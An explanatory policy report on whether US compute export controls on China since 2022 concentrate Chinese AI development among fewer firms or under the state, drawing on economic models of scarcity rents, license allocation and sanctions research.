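# Do compute export controls centralize AI development in the countries they target?

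## What the chip controls restrict and what centralization would mean

Compute export controls are government rules that limit foreign access to the processing power used for artificial intelligence. The United States introduced its main set, aimed at China, in October 2022 and has rewritten it several times since. The rules cover advanced AI chips, the machines that make those chips and, since November 2026, the renting of chips located in a third country. US officials say the controls are meant to keep China's armed forces and intelligence services from building on the most capable AI systems.

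The controls may also change who builds AI inside China. Research on sanctions suggests that scarcity can enrich firms close to the government while smaller ones go under. If chips follow that pattern, a policy meant to slow China's AI industry could also concentrate it in fewer firms or in the state. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists centralization of power among the risks of governing AI through its hardware. It is hard to establish whether the controls have had this effect in China, partly because "centralization" can mean several things and partly because Chinese AI had other reasons to centralize.

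### Compute and the few companies that supply it

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. Training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text or images, takes more compute than any other part of development. The general performance of language models has risen predictably as developers used more compute.

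Because chips are physical objects, they are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. A seller can refuse to supply chips, officials can count them, and a data center with thousands of them uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues argued that these properties make compute an unusually good point for governments to intervene. They also pointed out that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do. Some specialized systems perform well with very little compute, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so having few chips does not necessarily shut out a small developer with good ideas.

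The US can restrict the supply of AI chips because few companies provide them or the equipment to make them. According to *Beyond Chips*, an overview by the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, Nvidia's chips made up 67% of the world's AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google's 18% and Amazon's 11%. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, had a small but growing part of the rest. Chipmaking equipment comes mostly from three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one Japanese firm (Tokyo Electron) and one Dutch firm (ASML), so the US needs the cooperation of only a couple of allies. US rules also cover chips made in foreign factories that use American equipment, which matters because Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan.

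### The rules on China, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, issued the first package of controls on October 7, 2022. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the package required licenses for advanced chips, goods going into Chinese supercomputers, and chipmaking equipment. License applications for equipment going to Chinese-owned plants that made advanced logic chips, at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, faced a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse unless they find a strong reason to agree. Officials reviewed applications for multinationals' plants in China case by case.

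The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia soon got around it by building a version for China, the A800, with a slower connection. The South China Morning Post's *US further restricts China from AI chips to hinder military development* reports that US officials, after watching this for a year, dropped the test of connection speed on October 17, 2023 and looked at computing performance alone.

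According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the new thresholds use "total processing performance" (TPP), a score that combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the number of bits in each operation. A data center chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The density test covers modern chips that are deliberately small, which a buyer could otherwise buy in bulk.

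The 2023 package also restricted sales to Chinese companies abroad. A seller anywhere in the world now needed a license to supply controlled chips to a company headquartered in China or to its foreign subsidiaries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated this requirement in guidance in May 2026. CSET noted when the 2023 package came out that a Chinese company could still legally rent the same chips from a cloud provider outside China, including an American one.

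Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that the H20 now needed a license, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use (NVIDIA, 2025). The limits also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, according to Fortune (2025).

The United States then relaxed its controls. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and for chips of similar or lower performance. To qualify, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product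 to China as it ships to US customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. A large cloud company with a compliance department can probably meet these conditions more easily than an AI startup can.

Few H200s reached China at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licenses granted up to May 2026 and marked as not yet shipped. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that by August Beijing was admitting the chips only case by case. In November Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip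 shipments despite US approval* (2026). By 2026, then, both Washington and Beijing were limiting the supply of foreign chips, so US controls did not cause all of the scarcity in China.

The US narrowed the rental route last. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, greatly narrows that exception. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, in any country, that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,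 Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion, though most American companies operating there are exempt.

The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at a total score of 12,000,000 across data centers that work as one. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, while leading developers train on tens of thousands. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Records from 2026 can therefore show almost none of the rule's effect.

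The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next, which could affect which AI developers survive. Platform companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba run these systems on a vast scale. The exemption does not cover training a chatbot, but a platform company could run its recommendations on rented chips abroad and keep its chips at home for model work. A company founded to build AI models usually has no recommender system to move abroad, so it could not free up chips this way.

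Russia and Iran have been under the same chip limits since October 2023, when BIS extended them to countries under a US arms embargo. The January 2026 easing applies only to China and Macau, so applications to export H200s to Russia or Iran still face a presumption of denial. The remote-access rule also covers Russian and Iranian companies. Both countries are under much broader US sanctions, so the effect of the chip rules there is hard to isolate.

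### Fewer firms, more state ownership, more dependence

People who say that controls "centralize" an industry may mean any of three changes. The first is market concentration, where fewer firms hold more of a market or a resource. The second is state ownership, where government bodies acquire shares or votes in the firms. The third is dependence, where firms, whoever owns them, need permits, loans, electricity or chips from officials to keep operating.

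These forms of centralization can easily occur separately. One private company can dominate a market with no state shareholders. A government can hold stakes in twenty firms that compete hard with each other. Twenty wholly private firms can all need the same ministry's permission to import chips. Scarcity leads most directly to this last situation, because somebody has to decide who gets the chips, but ownership records would not reveal it.

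The answer can also differ between making chips, owning them and building models with them. A modern chip factory costs many billions of dollars, and equipment controls make it harder to build, so chipmaking could end up with one or two state-backed producers while dozens of companies keep releasing models. Chip design might even become less concentrated, because Nvidia can take most of the market when it sells freely, and several domestic designers may divide its share once controls shut it out.

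A developer that owns no chips can still train a model if an owner will rent to it at a price it can afford. The developer then depends on that owner, who may be building a competing model. This dependence is private and should not be counted as state control unless the owner answers to the state.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

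H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four companies own all the AI chips in a country, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest company sells its chips to the largest, the shares become 50%, 30% and 20% and the index rises to 3,800. Four equal companies would score 2,500, and a monopolist would score 10,000. The American Action Forum's shares for Nvidia, Google and Amazon imply an index slightly above 4,900 for the world supply of AI compute. This concentration is why the United States has leverage.

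The index doesn't account for who owns the companies or how many chips they have in total, and both matter here. The four companies would score 3,000 whether they belonged to private investors or to a ministry. If they own 100,000 chips between them and a competitive model takes 10,000 chips to train, all four can compete. If controls then halve every company's stock, the index stays at 3,000 because the shares haven't changed. But the smallest company now has 5,000 chips and can no longer train a competitive model on its own, so the number of companies that can falls from four to three.

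### China with controls and China without them

To measure the effect of the controls, we would have to compare China as it is with China in the same year had the United States never imposed them. Nobody can observe the second case, so we can only estimate it, and some methods do this poorly. Comparing 2021 with 2026 is among the worst. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the first rules, and the rush of money and companies into language models that followed would have reshaped the Chinese industry under any export policy.

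At least three other causes could have centralized the industry without export controls. The most obvious is economies of scale. Training a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million do, so large firms can spread the cost over more users than small firms can. If this is the main cause, AI development should also centralize in countries that face no controls, including the United States.

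The effect of China's own industrial policy is harder to separate from that of the controls. China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 well before the controls, and American officials cited that goal when they announced the 2022 rules. Policies that were already in place by then, or that favor AI firms with little need for advanced chips, are a real alternative explanation for centralization. But part of Chinese policy since then has been a reaction to the controls. If officials steer chips to chosen firms because the controls made chips scarce, that steering is part of the controls' effect, and an analyst who treats it as a separate cause will understate that effect.

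Independent developers can also run losses for years, then sell or close when investors pull back, regardless of how many chips they have. If a developer had enough compute but still could not pay its staff, that would suggest the cause was finance rather than a chip shortage. The two causes can overlap, since investors may also pull back because they expect a company to run short of chips.

If the controls are causing the change, it should come soon after each rule takes effect and be greatest among the companies that most need the restricted chips. Even this test is imprecise. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely for a while on chips they had already imported, so a developer that stopped training large models in 2025 may have done so because of a rule from 2023.

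## Economic models of who gains when supply is restricted

A limit on chip sales raises the value of each chip that still gets through. Economists have studied for decades who captures that gain, and their answers depend heavily on how the remaining chips reach buyers. The same limit can therefore ruin small AI developers in one model and leave the number of firms unchanged in another.

### The value of a scarce chip

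Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese demand for an imported AI chip follows the line

P = 100 − Q

where Q is the number of chips in thousands and P is the highest price, in thousands of dollars, at which buyers will take all of them. The most profitable uses justify almost $100,000 per chip, and each further thousand chips goes to uses worth $1,000 less. At a world price of $30,000, buyers take 70,000 chips, because 100 − 70 = 30.

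Now the exporting country lets only 30,000 chips through. Buyers outbid each other until the price in China reaches 100 − 30 = 70, or $70,000, while the chips still cost $30,000 abroad. Anyone who can buy at the foreign price and resell at the Chinese one gains $40,000 per chip:

Rent = (70 − 30) × 30 = 1,200

Multiplying the extra profit per chip by the number of chips gives $1.2 billion. Economists call this profit a scarcity rent, and it goes to whoever obtains a restricted good at less than its scarcity value.

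The 40,000 chips that no longer arrive cause a further loss. Buyers valued them at between $30,000 and $70,000 each, so they would have gained $20,000 per chip on average:

Further loss = ½ × (70 − 30) × (70 − 30) = 800

Nobody collects this $0.8 billion. If none of the rent goes to the buyers either, they lose $2 billion between them.

### Auctions, licenses, smugglers and sellers

An auction can concentrate an industry even without favoritism. If the Chinese government bought all 30,000 of these chips and auctioned them, a startup that needed 1,000 would pay $70 million instead of $30 million, and the government would keep the rent. Political connections wouldn't help anyone get chips, but the startup could still lose out to a platform company such as Alibaba, which has more cash and greater economies of scale.

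Suppose instead that officials issue licenses that let companies import chips at $30,000 each. A startup with a license for 1,000 chips is $40 million better off than one that has to buy them from a license holder at $70,000 each, if it can buy them at all. Where resale is legal, the license works like a gift of cash, since the holder could sell the chips at the Chinese price. A company that runs at a loss may need the money to survive.

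If officials ban resale, some chips also end up in less valuable uses. In a lottery among everyone willing to pay $30,000, the average chip would go to a use worth $65,000, compared with $85,000 if the highest bidders got the chips. Over 30,000 chips, the difference is another $0.6 billion. But a lottery would give the startup the same odds as a platform company asking for the same number of chips.

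Smugglers add to the supply. If they can deliver chips at a total cost of $60,000 each, including the purchase abroad, they will keep bringing them in until the price falls to $60,000, which happens when the total supply reaches 40,000 chips. The startup can then buy its 1,000 chips for $60 million without asking any official. The rent on the 30,000 legal chips shrinks to $0.9 billion, and a smuggler with unusually low costs, perhaps because of a contact in customs, also earns a rent.

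The foreign seller can also take the rent by charging $70,000. A Chinese import license is then worth nothing, so nobody has a reason to court officials for one. The startup pays the same as in the auction, but the rent leaves the country. Similarly, the American government's 25% fee on H200 sales would give it $17,500 of the $40,000 rent on a $70,000 chip.

Every developer pays the same high price in the auction and under the seller's markup. Licensing is the bigger concern for small firms because they pay $70,000 while some of their rivals pay $30,000.

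### What companies spend to win a license

Companies will spend money to win a share of $1.2 billion. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), the economist Anne Krueger worked out what this competition costs a country that rations imports by license.

In Krueger's model, a small country grows food, exports some of it and imports consumer goods at fixed world prices. Labor is the only input. Once licenses limit imports, importing pays better than farming, so people leave the farms to seek licenses until the average income in the import trade, counting those who fail to get a license, falls to the farm wage. At that point the total rent equals what the unsuccessful license seekers would have earned on the farms.

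The country therefore loses the whole rent on top of the ordinary loss from the restriction. In the chip example, the total loss is $0.8 billion plus $1.2 billion, or $2 billion. This result holds only if there is full competition for licenses. The rent also somewhat overstates the lost output if each extra farm worker adds less than the one before.

The rents from import licenses can be large. Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, about 70% of them from import licenses. In Turkey in 1968, import licenses alone produced rents of about 15% of national product. Both figures are rough, and the Turkish one is extrapolated from a sample of about a tenth of imports.

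Krueger also showed that the rule for allocating licenses affects the size of firms. Where officials grant licenses in proportion to factory capacity, firms build unneeded factories to qualify. A government that allocated chips by data center space would create the same incentive, and few startups could afford to build empty data centers. Where officials instead divide licenses among all applicants and anyone may apply, too many firms enter and each gets too few goods to work at an efficient size. This disperses the industry rather than concentrating it, but it could be just as damaging for AI, because ten developers with 3,000 chips each may all be too small to train a competitive model.

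When officials decide each case, firms move to the capital, travel there to lobby, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes. Part of the rent then goes to the officials. This model most closely matches Beijing's case-by-case admission of H200s in 2026, but we can't predict whom officials will favor from their discretion alone.

One of Krueger's conclusions gives even an honest government a reason to centralize. If firms waste resources competing for import licenses, the government can stop the waste by letting only one firm import. The country's real income would then generally be higher than under open competition for licenses, although the gains would go to the favored firm.

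### Sanctions and the people who profit from them

Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1988), in *The Theory of International Economic Sanctions*, applied the economics of interest groups to restrictions that come from abroad, whereas Krueger's restriction comes from the country's own government. In their model, pressure from supporters and opponents determines a government's policy, and people demand less of a policy when their incomes fall or when it becomes more expensive.

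In a later restatement, *Alternatives to Comprehensive Sanctions*, Kaempfer and Lowenberg (2000) explained that sanctions can weaken a policy by making its supporters poorer, or strengthen it by making its opponents poorer, because opposition costs money too. In a separate version of the theory, sanctions signal foreign disapproval, which persuades people that the opposition might win, so more of them join it. If we apply this to AI, the effect of chip controls on state direction of the industry depends on whether the companies that benefit from state direction lose more than those that would rather be left alone.

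The number of countries restricting sales affects who gets the rents. When the United States alone cut grain sales to the Soviet Union, farmers in Canada, Australia and Argentina sold more at higher prices, so much of the rent went to them. Kaempfer and Lowenberg contrasted this with a broad alliance that stops selling computers to Iraq. Only illegal trade would remain, Iraqi merchants would probably run much of it, and the rent would stay in Iraq. A target country's leaders are among those best placed to take such rents, and they cited Rhodesia, Haiti and Serbia as cases where leaders did so.

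The chip controls look more like the Iraqi example than the grain embargo. The US acts with only a few allies, but its rules cover most of the world's advanced chips, so China has no alternative supplier of the best ones comparable to the Canadian farmers. Most of the rent should therefore arise inside China, going to smugglers, license holders and domestic chipmakers that can charge more without competition from Nvidia. Data centers in Southeast Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies are a partial exception, at least until the November 2026 rule takes effect.

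The rent does not necessarily strengthen the ruler. *International Economic Sanctions Against a Dictator* (Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens, 2004) models an autocrat who stays in power through both loyalty and repression. Sanctions change the price of both, and either the autocrat or the opposition may capture the rents. In the case of chips, an independent developer with good access to smuggled supply could therefore gain more than a developer the state favors.

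### A ruler who takes a share of the profits

In *All The President's Money*, Kondor and Ujhelyi (2024) asked how many firms a self-interested ruler would allow. In their model, the ruler decides who may found a firm, demands part of the profits in return, and cares to some degree about the population's welfare. They had in mind countries such as Russia, Turkey and Hungary, where a leader has great power over business but cannot seize everything.

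In a simplified version with invented numbers, an industry yields total profits of 100 before the cost of founding firms, and each firm costs 10 to found. With free entry, ten firms share the market and each earns 10, just enough to cover its cost, so the ruler can take nothing without driving firms out. The ruler needs concentration to create profits to take. If the ruler allows only six firms, each earns about 16.7, keeps 10 and hands over 6.7, and the ruler collects 40.

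Two things limit how much the ruler can collect. Founders can refuse the deal and take a job instead, so the ruler must leave each of them at least 10. They can also hide profits or move them abroad. If they could escape with 60% of the profits, cutting the number of firms to five would not bring the ruler any more. Each firm would earn 20, the ruler would have to leave its owner 12 to keep them loyal, and the ruler's total would again be 40.

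In the full model, a greedy enough ruler restricts entry further anyway, because doing so also raises incomes elsewhere in the economy, which raises the industry's profits. Owners then keep more than their costs, and Kondor and Ujhelyi call these owners oligarchs. Their presence is a sign of the ruler's greed, but having to pay them makes the ruler somewhat less keen to restrict entry.

Taken as it stands, the model predicts that chip controls do not cause centralization, because they are a restriction on inputs. In the model, sanctions that raise the cost of inputs do not change the number of firms or the ruler's income. Every firm passes its higher costs on to customers, who bear the whole loss. By contrast, in a country that already has oligarchs, freezing the foreign assets of the ruler or the oligarchs leads to fewer firms. A ruler who has lost money wants more of it, and oligarchs who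 have lost money need a bigger share to stay loyal.

But the assumptions behind this result fit AI chips badly. In the model, every firm can buy the input at the same higher price, and customers always spend the same share of their income on the industry. If officials decide who gets chips at all, the shortage also gives them power over the developers. Kondor and Ujhelyi showed that a ruler who gains power over one industry allows fewer firms in it but more in others, although they did not model rationed inputs.

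In this model, a property developer depends on government licenses, while a technology company sells to the world and could move abroad. An AI developer used to resemble the technology company, but if it needs a government permit for every shipment of chips, it starts to resemble the property developer. The model therefore implies that the permits would centralize AI development, and that chip controls would not if they left China's government with no say over imports.

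### Keeping chosen firms alive

A government may also protect firms because it needs what they make. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) models this behavior, which it calls shielding, and finds that Russian company data fit the theory.

In their model, sanctions cut certain firms off from some foreign inputs. The firms switch to domestic ones and their costs per unit rise. Each firm then learns whether private demand for its product is high or low. If demand is high, the firm survives on its own. If demand is low, it closes unless the government offers a contract generous enough to cover its losses, and the government does so only if it values the product at or above a threshold:

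Threshold = (F ÷ A) × c^(σ−1) − θ

Here F is the firm's fixed cost, c is its cost per unit, θ is its private demand in a bad year, σ is how strongly customers react to prices, and A is a constant that depends on σ. If σ = 2, then A = ¼. With F = 10, θ = 20 and c = 1, the threshold is 40 − 20 = 20. If sanctions raise c to 1.25, the threshold rises to 50 − 20 = 30. A firm whose product the government values at 25 would then survive a bad year without sanctions but close with them. A firm whose product it values at 35 would survive either way, but at greater cost to the government with sanctions.

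In the model, the government bears more of the loss when it has a stronger bargaining position, because it then also keeps more of the benefit from the contract.

Shielding gives a firm money that keeps it in business, but does not restore its output. Ahn and Ludema found that a shielded firm cuts production by the same proportion as an unshielded one with strong private demand, since both face the same higher costs. This is a serious limit for AI, because a subsidy can pay a developer's staff through a bad year but cannot buy chips that nobody will sell. A government that wants its chosen developer to train large models must also find chips for it, possibly from other companies.

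If this model describes AI, the developers most at risk are those with weak sales and nothing the state particularly wants. Developers of popular chatbots would survive on their own revenue. The firms that the government shields would come to depend on it, even if it never bought a share in them. But Ahn and Ludema modeled sanctions on selected firms, whereas chip controls raise costs for the whole Chinese industry at once, so shielding every firm would be much more expensive.

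### Empty treasuries and efficient newcomers

A government can support favored companies only if it has money. *Dealing with Tyranny*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, argues that sanctions can drain the budget some rulers use to reward their supporters. Monarchs and personalist rulers, whose power rests on themselves more than on a party or an army, rely heavily on foreign aid and trade taxes to fund these rewards, so sanctions are more likely to destabilize them than other autocrats. A ruler who lost this revenue would have less to spend on favored companies.

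The argument is weak for chips in China because China is a one-party state and the controls cut off an import without taking away much state revenue. The argument is stronger for countries under broad sanctions, such as Russia and Iran.

Even there, a poorer ruler might not loosen control. *Targeting Autocrats* (Oechslin, 2013) offers a model to explain why governments under sanctions so often adopt policies that make the damage worse. In it, autocrats deliberately provide fewer public goods to keep private business unproductive and potential challengers poor. Independent companies would then suffer from both the sanctions and their own government's response.

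Chip controls may not favor large firms, because scarcity rewards companies that can manage with fewer chips. If a newcomer can train a model on 5,000 chips and its established rival needs 10,000, the newcomer saves $150 million when chips sell for $30,000 each. If a shortage raises the price to $70,000, it saves $350 million, so the value of its better methods more than doubles. The newcomer also needs a license for only half as many chips.

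China's strategy offers some support for this. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) attributes China's focus on cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, partly to US export controls. Open-weight models can help small companies because adapting an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave a less flattering explanation in a 2026 post on what AI leadership might look like in 2028. It credited Chinese developers' talent but also blamed loopholes in the controls and large-scale "distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic competes with these developers and argues for tight controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. But both explanations could be partly right, and distillation is also a way for a company with few chips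 to keep up.

The larger difficulty is that large developers can copy efficient methods. Once the rival copies the newcomer's technique, it can use its 10,000 chips to train two models or one much larger model, and the newcomer loses its advantage. Efficiency protects small developers only if they keep finding new methods faster than large ones copy them.

### China's national AI project in AI 2027

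The best-known prediction that China will centralize AI comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might surpass humans. In the scenario, China begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026. Over the following year, its best researchers join a collective led by a fictional company called DeepCent. The collective uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Most of the remaining compute is tied up in uses such as recommendation algorithms or scattered across small clusters.

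In the scenario, China centralizes its AI development because of the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Export controls are part of the reason it is behind in that race. The scenario attributes China's shortage of compute to "chip export controls and lack of government support", which together leave the country with about 12% of the world's AI compute and its best company about six months behind the leading American one. China's leader has avoided a big AI push because he distrusts software companies, but he changes his mind when hawks in the Communist Party warn that China can no longer ignore the race.

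The American side of the story also suggests that centralization doesn't require scarcity. In February 2027, US officials discuss nationalizing the leading American developer, which has far more chips than DeepCent, and the president decides against it. *AI 2027* doesn't depict a China without export controls, so we can't use it to judge whether China's leader would still have centralized AI development with plenty of chips.

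There is still a sound argument for pooling chips when they are scarce. If a competitive model takes 10,000 chips, the 70,000 chips in the earlier example could support seven projects at once, while 30,000 could support only three. If those 30,000 were split evenly among six companies, none could train a competitive model until some of them combined their chips. If the next generation of models took 30,000 chips each, only one national project would be possible.

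But companies can combine chips without nationalization, by renting to each other or merging. The arithmetic is a reason to expect fewer projects. State control in *AI 2027* also depends on a government that believes it is in a race and doesn't trust private companies to win it.

The accounts disagree most about the number of firms:

| Account | Chips | Firms | State control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Go to the highest bidders | Fewer if small firms lack cash | State collects the rent but does not choose the buyers |
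| Markup by the foreign seller | Go to the highest bidders | Fewer if small firms lack cash | No increase |
| Smuggling | Supply rises and the price falls | Small firms keep access at a high price | Weaker, unless officials run the trade |
| Krueger: equal shares for all applicants | Arrive in small lots | More firms, each inefficiently small | Limited by the fixed rule |
| Krueger: officials decide | Go to firms that win officials over | Depends on whom officials favor | More dependence on officials |
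| Kaempfer and Lowenberg | Rents stay in the country if few legal sellers remain | No direct prediction | Rises if its opponents lose more than its supporters |
| Kondor and Ujhelyi | Cost more for every firm | No change, or fewer if permits give the ruler more power | No change, or more if officials issue permits |
| Ahn and Ludema | Remain scarce even for shielded firms | Weak firms close if the state does not need them | More dependence, without state ownership |
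| *Dealing with Tyranny* | No direct prediction | Fewer favored firms | Weaker, mainly under personalist rulers and monarchs |
| Efficient newcomers | Each chip does more work | Small firms survive while their methods stay ahead | No increase |
| *AI 2027* | Over 80% of new chips go to one site | One national collective | Nationalization, prompted by the race |

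## Comparisons of sanctioned countries: rulers, rents and private business

The economic models disagree about whether foreign restrictions strengthen or weaken a government's control over business. Political scientists have tested a related question across many countries, namely whether sanctions weaken the rulers they target. Their datasets record when leaders fell and how harshly governments treated opponents, but not how many firms survived. These data can show whether a government under sanctions usually keeps the power to steer an industry, but learning how governments use that power requires studying individual countries. Rhodesia, Iraq and Iran are among the best-known cases.

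### Do sanctions bring leaders down?

*Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?* (Marinov, 2005) found that they do. The study compared how long leaders lasted with and without sanctions in 136 countries from 1947 to 1999, according to openDemocracy's *Sanctions and regime survival*.

Researchers often express such comparisons as a hazard, which is roughly the chance that a leader who is in office at the start of a year loses it during that year:

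h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βS)

Here h₀(t) is the ordinary risk for a leader who has ruled for t years, and S is 1 under sanctions and 0 otherwise. The data determine β. If β were 0.3, sanctions would multiply the risk by about 1.35, so a leader with a 10% chance of losing power that year would instead have about a 13.5% chance.

Comparing sanctioned leaders with others can mislead, because Western governments often impose sanctions after a coup or a stolen election, when the leader may already be in danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 leaders are vulnerable and have a 20% chance of losing office in a given year, while another 100 are secure and have a 5% chance. Sanctions fall on 40 of the vulnerable leaders and 10 of the secure ones, and have no effect. On average, 8.5 of the 50 sanctioned leaders would lose office, or 17%, against 16.5 of the other 150, or 11%. A researcher who simply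 compared the two groups would conclude that sanctions raise the risk by more than half.

*Hazards or Hassles* (Licht 2015) adjusted for such differences in prior risk and used better data on how leaders lose office. The estimated effect became much smaller, and Licht concluded that sanctions rarely destabilize their targets. This result is more believable because it addresses the most obvious flaw in the comparison, although such adjustments are always incomplete because they can only correct for measured risks.

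### Personal dictators and ruling parties

Averages across all countries may also hide large differences between types of government. *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, examined authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997 with survival models that correct for how sanctioning governments choose their targets. Sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose power, including through coups, but had little effect on leaders of single-party and military regimes.

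The categories come from the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In a single-party regime, the party controls officials' careers, hands out benefits and has some power over the leader, so rival factions have more reason to cooperate. Escribà-Folch and Wright attribute the difference mainly to money. Personal rulers depend on foreign revenue to pay supporters, whereas a ruling party can raise taxes and move spending toward rewards and repression.

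Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2026), in *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type*, reached a similar result for single-party states using newer data on 309 sanctions episodes from 1990 to 2018, including suspensions of aid. They counted sanctions as successful if the target made at least partial concessions. Single-party regimes and monarchies resisted best. Escribà-Folch and Wright, by contrast, had placed monarchies among the vulnerable regimes, and researchers also disagree about military regimes.

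This makes it risky to apply findings about personal dictatorships to China. They would suggest that external pressure drains the ruler's patronage and perhaps leaves private companies freer. A party state is more likely to respond by collecting more revenue and redirecting it, which in an AI industry could mean loans, contracts or chips for chosen developers.

Even the single-party result is based on countries quite unlike China. China accounts for 2 of Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti's 309 episodes, while Fiji accounts for 12. Many of the other targets were poor and depended on aid. China has also moved some way toward personal rule since it abolished presidential term limits in 2018, so Geddes's categories fit it less well than they once did. But the Communist Party still controls careers, and the Chinese state does not depend on foreign aid.

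### Less political freedom, more repression

A leader who survives sanctions may end up with more control over the population. Peksen and Drury (2010), in *Coercive or corrosive*, analyzed countries year by year from 1972 to 2000 and found that sanctions significantly reduced democratic freedoms, both immediately and over the longer term. They argued that rulers restrict liberties because they see sanctions as a threat to their authority, and use economic hardship to weaken opponents. In a companion article, *Economic Sanctions and Political Repression*, they found that continued sanctions increased repression even when the sanctioning country wanted to promote human rights.

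Part of this argument resembles rent capture. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti summarize earlier research in which a government gains bargaining power at home because it influences who gets goods as they become scarcer. The ruler may then find sanctions tolerable, or even useful.

Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman disputed the pessimistic conclusion in *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*. They accepted that severe repression has often followed sanctions, but pointed to research that links economic stress to political change. They also found that sanctions demanding democracy are associated with more changes of leader and regime. Both findings could be right, since a government may arrest its critics and still fall.

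We can infer little about Chinese AI companies from either finding. The chip controls aren't tied to demands for elections, and a shortage of AI chips hardly threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, so the Party has less reason to crack down. Political freedom in China was also so limited before 2022 that a further fall would barely show up in a standard index. And a country can lose political freedoms while its number of firms stays the same.

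Peksen and Drury found that comprehensive sanctions did more damage to democracy than limited ones. In *Better or worse?*, Peksen (2009) found that comprehensive sanctions also did more harm to human rights, and that sanctions by several countries did more harm than sanctions by one. On this evidence, restricting a single product should have a much smaller political effect than a full embargo.

### Rulers who make use of sanctions

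Governments can also turn foreign pressure into an argument for their own rule. *Sanctions can be counter-productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes* (Grauvogel and von Soest, 2015) covers 120 sanctions episodes from 1990 to 2011. Experts rated how strongly each regime claimed a right to rule, because opinion polls in repressive countries are unreliable. The survey therefore did not measure whether people believed those claims.

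They identified three ways in which strong claims help a ruler. The ruling elite holds together, as in Zimbabwe, where some officials asked the European Union to keep them on its sanctions list because they feared removal would mark them as traitors. The government can brand its critics as unpatriotic, as in Russia and Uzbekistan. More of the population may also accept the official story, especially where the state controls the media.

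Their working paper, *Claims to Legitimacy Matter*, used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions and not for the average effect of each one. Researchers score from 0 to 1 how well each case fits a condition. A case fits a combination only as well as it fits the weakest condition in it. They then check how consistently the outcome accompanies the combination:

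Consistency = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) ÷ Σ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is how well case i fits the combination and yᵢ is how fully it shows the outcome. Suppose three invented cases have x scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and y scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The smaller score in each case adds up to 1.9 across the three, and the x scores add up to 2.0, so the consistency is 1.9/2.0, or 0.95. A high consistency means that the combination and the outcome go together, but it doesn't estimate how the ruler would have done without sanctions.

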